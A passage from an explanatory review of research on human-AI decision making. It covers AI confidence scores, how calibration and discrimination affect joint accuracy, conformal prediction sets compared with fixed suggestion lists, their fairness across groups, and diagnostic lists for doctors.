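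This assumes that the worker does as well on the leaves that are hard for B as on any others. If the same leaves are hard for both, and the worker gets only 15 of those 50 right, the total falls to 60 and B's advantage disappears. A confidence score is most useful when it is reliable in cases where the person is unsure. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played an online card game with an AI's help. They did better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and also when the researchers adjusted the AI's scores to be right on average at each level of the player's confidence.

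Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how accuracy and discrimination combine. They call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and measure it by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are useless for telling them apart, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Program B's AUC is about 0.85, counting ties as half. For an ideal user, their formula is

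joint accuracy = c × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

Here c is the person's accuracy when working alone, and θ is the AI's accuracy. d is the distance between the AI's average scores on right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations after converting the scores to log-odds. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first part of the formula covers the cases where the AI's score is too low and the person keeps their own answer. The second part covers the AI's correct answers that the person accepts.

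If a person and an AI are each right 55% of the time, and the AI's confidence scores have an AUC of 0.99, then d is about 3.29 and r is −1.645. The ideal user therefore rejects 5% of the AI's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.55 × (0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.95) + 0.55 × 0.95, or about 77%. The pair could be right this much more often than either alone because the user can tell from the scores when to accept the AI's answer.

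Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, each randomly assigned one of five AIs. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave their answer and confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise before learning the right answer. The last column below applies the formula to someone who is right 55% of the time without the AI, the average for all participants.

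| AI's accuracy | AUC of its scores | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People using the 55%-accurate AI did reliably better than people using any of the first three AIs, all of which were more accurate. Confidence ratings that better distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones also made people more likely to score higher than both the AI and their own unaided answers.

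The researchers generated these confidence scores artificially, and an AUC of 0.99 is close to perfect. Designers will seldom face such a stark choice. When Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones usually had higher AUCs too, with a correlation of 0.84. But some models had low accuracy and a high AUC, so a designer who checks only accuracy could pick the wrong model.

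### Can people correct a badly calibrated AI?

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A designer can often rescale the scores after training, but improving discrimination usually requires changing the model. Users may also learn to rescale the scores in their heads.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether 50 AI answers were correct. The task again appeared to involve counting dots, but the numbers of dots were equal, so only the AI's confidence score could help. Participants learned after each judgment whether they were right.

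| AI's confidence scores | Accuracy on first 10 judgments | Accuracy on last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to interpret an overconfident AI's confidence scores almost as well as a standard AI's. According to the researchers' model, participants started out assuming that an AI with 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. By the end, those with the overconfident AI treated a score of 60% as roughly a one-in-three chance of being right, and a score of 80% as almost nine in ten. Reversed scores were much harder to interpret, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

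This makes it somewhat less likely that the shading did harm because the AI's confidence was poorly calibrated. Those participants also saw the right answer after every photograph, so they had 192 chances to learn. Perhaps the worst AI's confidence did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, which practice can't fix. But 16 shades of green are also harder to read than one number, and many real jobs don't provide prompt feedback.

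### Does the AI's confidence spread to its users?

An AI's confidence may change how sure people are of their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 alone again. In the middle round, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the AI could influence these only through earlier cases. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%.

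People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the second round. In the third round, without the AI, it moved partway back but was still closer than in the first. Half the participants were told after each prediction whether it was right. Their confidence moved less, and by the third round it was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than in the first.

For most participants, this harmed calibration. They were right about 64% of the time without the AI's help, and their accuracy did not reliably change between rounds. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% made them more overconfident. Moving towards the AI helped the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI and, up to a point, the 44 who were underconfident. More confident people were slightly more accurate in the first round, with a correlation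 of 0.17, but the correlation was close to zero in the later rounds.

People might also have become more confident through practice, since no group went through all three rounds without an AI. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. But people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time anyway. Giving different groups AIs with different average confidence would be a better test.

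When participants could revise their predictions after seeing the AI's, their average confidence in the final answer was within about 3 points of the AI's confidence, compared with 8 points for their first answer. Such similar confidence may be reasonable, since 88% of those final answers agreed with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The danger is that people will be just as confident in work they do alone.

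AI advice can raise people's confidence even without a confidence score. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who received the chatbot's incomplete plans became more confident in their own planning, even though they missed more of the removed steps. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people diagnosing symptoms with a voice assistant, agreement from the AI raised confidence by 0.96 scale points, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The drop was small because it averages people who kept their diagnosis and became less sure with people who switched and were slightly surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one. The rise after agreement fits the idea that a longer list could reassure people by including their own first guess.

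Displays that emphasise uncertainty can lower confidence instead. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer hard medical questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Showing an uncertainty score for the whole reply lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5. Accuracy was 62% with the score and 66% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence fell by about 0.2 points whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so the score didn't help people tell good answers from bad.

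Another group saw a separate score for each step of the chatbot's reasoning. Their confidence was even lower, at 3.96, but they opened the chatbot's links on only 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. Some people may treat uncertainty scores as a substitute for checking.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that specialists felt less confident when forecasts included their uncertainty. Their confidence was not reliably related to how well they did the task.

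### Adjusting people's confidence instead

If overconfident people reject good advice and underconfident people accept bad advice, a system might try to change how confident the person feels. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, estimate that this could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%, but that figure is misleading if taken at face value.

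In one study, 121 people read summaries of company earnings calls and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's prediction when it differed from theirs.

| AI's prediction | High confidence in own answer | Low confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 41% |
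| Wrong | 21% | 43% |

The claimed improvements are the 48% relative rise from 28% to 41% and the 52% relative fall from 43% to 21%. Both measure how often people took the AI's advice, not how often they were right. The researchers compared cases where people already felt more or less sure, rather than setting their confidence at a chosen level, so the cases may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

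The more serious problem is that low confidence was associated with accepting more advice, both right and wrong. A system would have to lower people's confidence when the AI was right and raise it when the AI was wrong, but a system that could tell when the AI was wrong could simply correct it. Without that ability, lowering everyone's confidence could do more harm than good, because acceptance of wrong advice varied more with confidence than acceptance of right advice did.

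Takayanagi and colleagues also found that simple models using traits of the person and the task could predict with 67% accuracy whether someone's confidence would be high or low. People were more confident after reading a summary with a positive or negative tone than after reading a neutral one, though the correlation between strength of tone and confidence was only 0.22. Rewriting financial information to make investors feel more or less confident would be a questionable use of this finding. Feedback on calibration, which Sieck and Arkes used, is a more honest way to reduce overconfidence.

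### Do people ignore or misread the numbers?

One objection to all these displays is that many people don't understand percentages or ignore them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found evidence of both problems. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer. Several switched between interpretations during the same interview.

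Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. People who saw a high-confidence indicator rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence one. This difference is tiny, considering that the percentage version showed either 85% or 30%. It did not depend reliably on whether confidence was shown as a percentage, a label or cautious wording, although people trusted the chatbot slightly less with percentages than with labels.

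So people can largely ignore a confidence score on an unfamiliar chatbot's answer, but these participants saw only one example and had no decision to make. In *Learning to Trust*, people who used the scores repeatedly and saw the results came to rely on them heavily. Experience with the scores may matter more than whether they appear as numbers or labels.

Expressing the AI's confidence in words can also cause problems, because the tone can affect whether people accept a suggestion. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, a moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's position. Overly confident language could discourage them from changing sides, and a hesitant tone could push them away from the AI's suggestion.

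The format can matter more when people compare several options. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies ranked by an AI. Some saw a decimal score beside each reply and others saw a traffic light. The AI ranked the right reply first for eight emails and second for the other two.

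The AI apparently got two emails wrong. On one, its first reply scored 0.50 and the correct second reply scored 0.24. The traffic lights showed these as yellow and red, and 84% of people chose correctly, compared with 96% of those who saw the numbers. On the other, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, so both replies got a yellow light, and 88% chose correctly with the lights but only 66% with the numbers. The red light seems to have put people off the correct reply, while the two yellow lights seem to have encouraged them to compare the replies. So where the colour boundaries fell mattered as much as whether people saw colours or numbers. Two emails are weak evidence, though. The numbers also led to better choices on a third email, where the AI seems to have been right, and the researchers could not explain why.

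Over all ten emails, people chose the right reply 91% of the time with the lights and 92% with the numbers. Always taking the AI's first choice would have scored 80%. Participants could check a reply against the email and the product information, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar plant. Nobody saw the ranked replies without lights or numbers, so the experiment can't show whether either display helped. Participants rated their workload at 32 out of 100 with the lights and 27 with the numbers, a difference that could be due to chance.

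## Fixed lists compared with lists that lengthen when the AI is unsure

The length of a list of suggestions can show the AI's confidence, as percentages and coloured bars do, if the list has one suggestion when the AI is nearly certain and several when it is not. Designers usually build these variable lists, called *prediction sets*, by conformal prediction. Two large trials have compared them with fixed lists, and the benefit was much clearer in one than in the other.

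### How conformal prediction builds a list

Suppose the plant clinic wants its lists to include the right disease at least 80% of the time. It needs a program that gives each disease a probability, and some leaves that were not used to train the program and whose diseases are known. Nine leaves are enough for an example, though a real clinic would want hundreds.

1. Score each of the nine leaves by subtracting the program's probability for the true disease from 1. If the program gave the true disease 90%, the score is 0.10. A high score means that the program rated the true disease as unlikely.
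2. Put the scores in order. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.
3. Find the threshold. With n leaves and an acceptable error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.75.
4. For each new leaf, list every disease with a score of 0.75 or less, which means every disease that the program rates at least 25% likely.

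| New leaf | Septoria leaf spot | Early blight | Bacterial spot | Target spot | Late blight | Names on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 38% | 26% | 4% | 2% | 3 |
| C | 22% | 21% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 0 |

Leaf C gets an empty list because no disease reaches 25%. In that case, the clinic could let the worker choose from all the diseases.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method works. If a new leaf comes from the same source as the nine, the score of its true disease is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the true disease is on the list. A poor program also reaches 80%, but with longer lists.

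Both main trials used a variant called RAPS, which changes only the score. An answer's score is the total probability of the answers ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability, plus a penalty that grows once the list passes a chosen length.

### What the guarantee does not promise

The 80% is an average over all the leaves the clinic will see, so it isn't the chance that any particular list includes the right disease. The program estimates that chance at 92% for leaf A and 94% for leaf B. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied research wrongly describes these guarantees as "personalized". No method can guarantee a chosen coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

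The average may not hold for a subgroup either. If three-quarters of the clinic's leaves are tomato and a quarter are pepper, its lists could include the right disease for 80% of all leaves but only 35% of pepper leaves, as long as they did so for 95% of tomato leaves. The clinic could fix this by calibrating separately for each crop, if it had enough leaves of both.

The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) built lists that included the right name for 96% of ordinary photographs, but this fell to 72% when they applied a strong "glass blur" effect. A clinic that switched to a worse camera might have the same problem without noticing it.

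### Three fixed suggestions or a variable list

For the main study in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people through Prolific and gave each of them one of three tasks. Some saw photographs of everyday objects taken from odd angles, each for only 0.22 seconds, and named the object from 20 options. Others chose which of 10 emotions best fitted a Reddit comment. The rest read a sentence from Wikipedia and chose which of 20 categories, such as politician or sports team, a highlighted name belonged to.

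In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the AI's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a variable list. The researchers calibrated the variable lists to have the same coverage as the fixed ones. Participants could see the coverage but not which answer the AI ranked highest, and they learned the right answer after each choice.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83% | 67% | 91% |
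| Average length of variable list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Coverage of fixed / variable lists | 95% / 94% | 94% / 92% | 98% / 98% |
| Fixed list against no help | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
| Variable list against no help | p = 0.00005, d = 0.8 | p < 0.00001, d = 1.0 | p < 0.00001, d = 1.0 |
| Variable list against fixed list | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p = 0.0008, d = 0.7 |

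People were more accurate with variable lists than with three fixed suggestions in every task. The effect size, d, was about half a standard deviation of people's scores. In the emotion task, they scored 59% with the variable list and 55% with the fixed one. The tests were one-sided, meaning that they tested only for an improvement, but the p-values for all three comparisons between the lists stay below 0.05 when doubled to allow for this.

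Variable lists didn't consistently save time. They made people reliably faster at classifying names, but not at the other two tasks.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from cases where the variable list had only one name. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but they followed it up by giving 50 more people variable lists of emotions with the same intended coverage but more names on average (2.77 instead of 2.49). Fewer of these lists had only one name, and accuracy was 57% instead of 59%. At any given list length, people were about equally accurate in both versions. This fits the idea that one-name lists account for most of the gain, although a difference of two percentage points between groups of 50 could easily be due to chance.

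Switching to a less accurate AI had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced the AI in the object task, which was right 83% of the time, with one that was right 61% of the time, people with variable lists lost much more accuracy than people with fixed lists of three names. The better AI produced more variable lists with only one name, while the fixed lists always had three.

A one-name list is a single suggestion that also shows that the AI is confident. The trial had no group that always saw only the AI's best answer, so it can't show that variable lists are better than single suggestions, with or without a percentage. The fixed lists were also at a disadvantage because, unlike a one-name list, they didn't show which answer was the AI's best. Ranking the three answers might have closed much of the gap, since people did much better with ranked names in the follow-up experiment by Subramanian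 and colleagues.

### Did people know when to trust the list?

Participants with variable lists chose an answer from the list about as often as the stated coverage would suggest.

| Task | Stated coverage | Chose from fixed list | Chose from variable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the changing length may help people judge when to trust a list. But the differences are only a point or two, and people who choose an answer outside the list 8% of the time may not be doing so in the cases where the list omits the correct answer.

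The bigger problem was choosing from the list. The variable list included the right emotion for about 92% of comments, but people scored only 59%, so for at least a third of the comments they chose something else when the right answer was on the list. Some of these mistakes are debatable. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the official answer was optimism, but approval was also on the list and seems just as reasonable.

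The screen may have encouraged people to trust some lists too much. It displayed a 92% probability that the answer was among the suggestions shown, but 92% was the average over all the lists.

In the emotion and name tasks, people did worse than the AI alone, even with variable lists. Always taking the AI's first answer would have scored 67% on emotions, 8 points more than people with variable lists scored. In the object task, every group beat the AI, including people with no help, but people with variable lists tended to do worse than those with no help on objects that the AI often got wrong, such as bandages and blankets.

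### Ten suggestions or a variable list

Zhang and colleagues tested much longer lists. They recruited 600 people and excluded one. The others each labeled 16 photographs, using 1,000 possible labels, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct answer. One group had no help, one saw the AI's top answer, one saw its top ten, and one saw a list of varying length. The top answer and the top ten came with the AI's confidence as percentages, while the variable list was in the AI's order but had no percentages. Everyone could search all the labels.

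The researchers added heavy blur, snow or frost effects to twelve of each person's photographs to make the AI less reliable. The other four were ordinary.

| Photographs | No help | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Variable list | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% | 57% |
| 4 ordinary | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| 12 corrupted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

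All three kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 20 points, and the variable list raised it slightly more than the other two. This small advantage depends on the mix of photographs. With 12 ordinary photographs and 4 corrupted ones, the same scores would average about 70% with one suggestion, 72% with ten and 71% with the variable list.

The overall scores also hide large reversals. Zhang and colleagues divided the photographs by how hard they were for the AI and by whether each photograph's variable list was short or long for its group. These are the results for the hard, corrupted photographs.

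| Hard, corrupted photographs | No help | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Variable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller lists (30 names on average): accuracy | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Smaller lists: coverage | – | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Larger lists (91 names on average): accuracy | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| Larger lists: coverage | – | 10% | 20% | 90% |

On the photographs with smaller lists, variable lists nearly doubled people's accuracy, while a single suggestion lowered it. The single suggestion was wrong for all of these photographs, so it could only mislead people or give them a clue to a similar label. On the photographs with larger lists, people were most accurate with no help or with a list of 91 names, and ten suggestions lowered their accuracy by 22 points.

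This is direct evidence that advice can stop people from finding answers they would have found alone. In the larger-list group, the ten suggestions included the right name for only 2 of the 10 photographs. People with no help scored 52% overall, so even if they always got those two right, they scored at least about 40% on the other eight. People with ten suggestions scored 30% overall, so they scored at most about 38% on those eight, and probably much less, because that figure assumes they never chose the right name when it was on the screen.

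Participants' behaviour fits this explanation. For corrupted photographs, 25% of people with ten suggestions and 48% of people with variable lists took all their answers from the AI's list. Only 3% of people with a single suggestion accepted it every time. A single wrong answer may be easier to dismiss than ten, and people who saw one suggestion were also much more likely to search through the labels themselves.

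The order reversed again on easy, corrupted photographs. People scored 90% with one suggestion, 86% with ten and 80% with a variable list. The AI's first answer was right for every one of these photographs, so all three displays included the right name and extra names could only distract people.

Each of the eight groups had only ten photographs, so these patterns may partly reflect which photographs the researchers chose. The hard, corrupted ones probably made variable lists look better than most such photographs would. Their lists had 90% coverage, but coverage averaged only about 80% across all photographs with the same five effects. Coverage for hard photographs must usually be below that average, because lists for easy ones nearly always include the right name.

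### Missing the right answer and overvaluing the help

Zhang and colleagues report that when people misnamed one of the ordinary photographs, the right name was on the screen 80% of the time with ten suggestions and 60% of the time with a variable list. Other figures in the paper give higher shares. The ten suggestions included the right name for 97.5% of these photographs, and people scored 76%, so the right name was on the screen for at least about 90% of their mistakes. The same calculation for variable lists gives about 80%. The published percentages may count only mistakes in which people chose another name from the list.

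When people with a list chose the wrong label, it was often close to the right one. Zhang and colleagues measured how many steps separated the two in a tree of categories. For hard, ordinary photographs with smaller lists, the average was 1.5 steps with a variable list, 1.8 with either one or ten suggestions, and 2.4 with no help. The difference could matter in a job where mistaking a dog for a cat is more serious than mistaking its breed.

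At the end, participants said how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to have the same display for another 16 photographs.

| Display | Would pay | Extra bonus earned over no help |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | $1.70 | $0.86 |
| Ten suggestions | $1.84 | $0.88 |
| Variable list | $1.78 | $0.98 |

Participants valued all three displays at about twice what they were worth. They overvalued ten suggestions the most and the variable list the least, but the differences are too small to be reliable. The amounts are rough guesses, because participants couldn't know how they would have done without help. Even so, people seem to overestimate AI suggestions in general, whether they see one or dozens.

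### Why the two trials differ

The two trials compared variable lists with quite different alternatives. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the variable lists averaged about two names and replaced a longer fixed list that hid the AI's top-ranked name. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the variable lists were often much longer than ten names, and only the fixed suggestions came with percentages. The variable lists therefore gave people more information about the AI's confidence in the first trial but took some away in the second.

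One-name lists were also less common in the trial by Zhang and colleagues than they would be in ordinary use. More than half of the 25,000 ordinary photographs they drew on had at most one name on the list, but they balanced easy and hard photographs, and shorter and longer lists, in the trial. This helped them learn when variable lists fail, but made the trial a poor guide to how much the lists would help on average. The AI's first suggestion was correct for 82% of the ordinary photographs. The best current classifiers are more accurate, so their variable lists would more often contain a single suggestion.

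Across the results, variable lists helped most when they were short, and extra suggestions had drawbacks even when the right answer was among them.

Neither trial asked people how confident they were in each answer or how difficult the task felt, so they can't show whether a longer list makes people suitably cautious or reassures them by including their own first guess. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, in which people given variable lists reported more trust in the AI and found it more useful than people given single suggestions. With only 15 people in each group, that trial was too small to show whether accuracy had improved enough to justify the extra trust.

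### Forbidding answers outside the list

If people often reject a list that contains the right answer, a designer could require them to choose from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers while sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. The strict version required people to choose from the list, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and choose any remaining category. Without a list, people were right 76% of the time, and the AI alone was right 85% of the time.

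People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level that gave competitive results. This is surprising, because a strict list that omits the right answer guarantees a mistake. The most likely explanation is that people with the lenient version lost more accuracy by rejecting lists that contained the right answer than they gained by rejecting lists that didn't. At the plant clinic, a strict list of five would lose the 2 leaves that the worker gets right when the disease isn't listed. The worker would still get more leaves right overall if the strict list stopped them from wrongly choosing an unlisted disease for 3 of the 85 leaves whose disease is listed.

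Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found that people were more accurate with shorter lists, provided that the list included the right answer and the photographs were not too easy. Shortening a list therefore helps people choose correctly from it but makes it more likely to omit the right answer, so the best coverage can be well below 100%.

People held to a strict list can be right only when it includes the right answer. On the hard, corrupted photographs that had larger variable lists, Zhang and colleagues' ten suggestions included the right name only 20% of the time. Forcing people to choose from those ten would have capped their accuracy at 20%. They scored 30% when they could answer outside the list and 52% with no help.

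Failing to find the right answer is also different from knowing it but being unable to enter it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system. They developed a way to keep the frequency of such harm below a chosen limit and tested it on people's answers from two earlier studies. Lower limits on harm reduced average accuracy. A photo-sorting company might accept more harm in return for higher average accuracy, but a doctor could hardly accept a system that rejects a diagnosis they have good reason to believe.

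*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the idea from single answers to a series of decisions. Participants played a game where they tried to save as much of a forest as possible from a wildfire, and an AI narrowed the actions they could take. As the title indicates, this improved their decisions. Each move changes the choices that follow, so average coverage across separate questions is a less natural measure of success here.

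### Lists that help with some groups more than others

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) examined whether variable lists help equally when people make decisions about different groups. The 600 participants identified people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or actors' emotions from voice recordings. The researchers compared results by the age group of the person in the photograph, and by the gender of the person in the biography or recording.

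Some participants had no help. A second set saw ordinary conformal lists, and a third saw lists the researchers calibrated separately for each group so that every group had about 90% coverage. Researchers often treat equal coverage as the standard of fairness for such lists. A fourth set saw lists built to have a chosen average length.

In the table, the first number is the largest difference in average list length between groups. The second is a ratio that shows how much more the lists improved the odds of a right answer for the group that benefited most than for the group that benefited least. A ratio of 1 means that all groups benefited equally.

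| Task | Chosen average length | Ordinary conformal lists | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | 1.10 names; 1.11 | 0.75 names; 1.26 | 3.16 names; 1.51 |
| Occupation from biography | 0.01 names; 1.34 | 0.03 names; 1.12 | 0.43 names; 1.33 |
| Emotion from voice | 0.12 names; 1.02 | 0.07 names; 1.01 | 0.71 names; 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equal-coverage lists benefited groups less equally than ordinary lists did. Some groups were harder for the AI, so it needed longer lists to reach the same coverage for them, and people found longer lists less useful. In the photograph task, equal-coverage lists multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.37 for photographs of the youngest group and by 0.91 for those of the oldest. If people had been right 60% of the time without help, they would have been right 67% of the time for the youngest group and 58% for the oldest with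 these lists. The decline for the oldest group could be due to chance.

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making list lengths, or the share of one-name lists, equal across groups. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that equal coverage can backfire. In the biography task, the lists with a chosen average length were almost exactly as long for women as for men, yet the benefits were as unequal as with equal coverage. The ratio of benefits can't fall below 1, so random variation tends to exaggerate the inequality, especially when comparing four age groups. The researchers report the ratio as a description of their data and did not test whether its differences between the kinds of list were reliable.

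Equal lengths also have a drawback, because the AI would omit the right answer more often for the groups on which it is already less accurate. If people had to choose from the list, they could never correct those omissions. A designer would need to measure people's final accuracy for each group, because neither coverage nor list length reliably shows it.

### There is no single best way to use a list

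Hullman and colleagues argue that a deeper problem with these trials is that nobody has defined good use of a prediction set. If an AI's probabilities are calibrated and the person knows nothing more than the AI, the best decision follows from the probabilities and how bad each mistake would be, but a list of possible answers without probabilities isn't enough to determine it.

An example adapted from theirs shows why. Before seeing a list, the plant worker gives early blight a 1/2 chance, Septoria leaf spot 1/3, and bacterial spot 1/6. A list with 95% average coverage then shows only Septoria and bacterial spot. The worker's new beliefs depend on how they interpret the list.

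| How the worker uses the list | Early blight | Septoria leaf spot | Bacterial spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Keeps 5% for unlisted diseases and rescales the rest | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treats the listed diseases as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Rescaling applies the average coverage to one particular list and ignores how the program chose the diseases on it. Ideally, the worker would know how often each disease was correct when this exact list appeared. Five diseases can form 32 different lists, so a busy clinic might gather enough records to work this out, but with 1,000 labels, most lists would never appear twice.

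The right choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that treating bacterial spot as Septoria would lose 100 plants, while treating Septoria as bacterial spot would lose 60. If we use the rescaled beliefs and ignore early blight, the expected loss is about 32 plants when treating for Septoria and about 38 when treating for bacterial spot. A worker who wants the lowest average loss therefore treats for Septoria, while one who wants to limit the worst possible loss treats for bacterial spot. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that limiting the worst loss among the listed answers is the best strategy for a risk-averse person who has only the list. This is the only case where the best use of a list is clear, and it may suit some medical decisions.

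People often know things that the AI doesn't, which complicates the use of both probabilities and lists. If bacterial spot had spread through the same greenhouse last year and the program had no record of it, the worker would be right to give that disease more weight than the program does. But if the worker already knew exactly how symptoms relate to diseases, the list would add nothing. A list can only help someone who has some relevant knowledge but not complete knowledge.

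*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users to show how much a list's usefulness depends on who is using it. The "expert verifier" always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and the "random guesser" picks any listed name. Adding names can only help the verifier, but each wrong name lowers the guesser's chance of success. With the 91-name lists in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the verifier would score 90% and the guesser about 1%. Real participants scored 51%.

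Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues also described different strategies. Of those with variable lists, about 39% said they looked at the AI's suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was on the list. Someone who checks a guess against a list should become much more confident if it is the only name there, but hardly more so if it is one of 91. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's decisions with those each strategy would produce, which would show how people actually use the lists. Asking people how confident they are before and after they see the list would also show whether they take its length into account.

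In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) make more direct use of what the person knows. The person proposes a list of plausible answers, and the AI then removes some and adds others. It uses one probability threshold for keeping the person's suggestions and another for adding its own. For example, if the worker proposed early blight and Septoria, the AI might keep either disease if it rated it at least 5% likely, but add a new one only if it rated it at least 30% likely.

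The designer limits how often the AI may remove a right answer that the person proposed and how often it may fail to add one that the person missed. With suitable limits, the combined lists had higher coverage than the person's or the AI's own lists, were shorter, or both. Noorani and colleagues assessed only the lists, so their results don't show whether people would choose more accurately from them. Seeing their own suggestions still on the list might also reassure a worker, even if the program kept them only because it rated them slightly above 5%.

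## Lists of possible diagnoses shown to doctors

Doctors already work with lists of possible answers. When a 50-year-old man arrives with sudden, severe chest pain, a doctor may suspect a heart attack but also consider a torn aorta and a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors call this ranked list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms a *differential diagnosis*. A list of AI suggestions therefore changes their work less than it changes the work of someone naming a plant or sorting photographs, who usually thinks of one answer at a time. Researchers can also compare the lists doctors write with and without the AI's help.

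### Being on the list and being first

Researchers can score a doctor's list in two ways. *List accuracy* is how often the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, and *first-choice accuracy* is how often it is at the top.

A chatbot can include the right diagnosis in its list much more often than it ranks that diagnosis first. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks in Oral and Maxillofacial Pathology* (2026), a review, describes a comparison of ChatGPT-4 with specialists on diseases of the mouth and jaw. ChatGPT-4 trailed the specialists by 7 percentage points at including the right diagnosis (80% against 87%), but by 20 points at ranking it first (62% against 82%).

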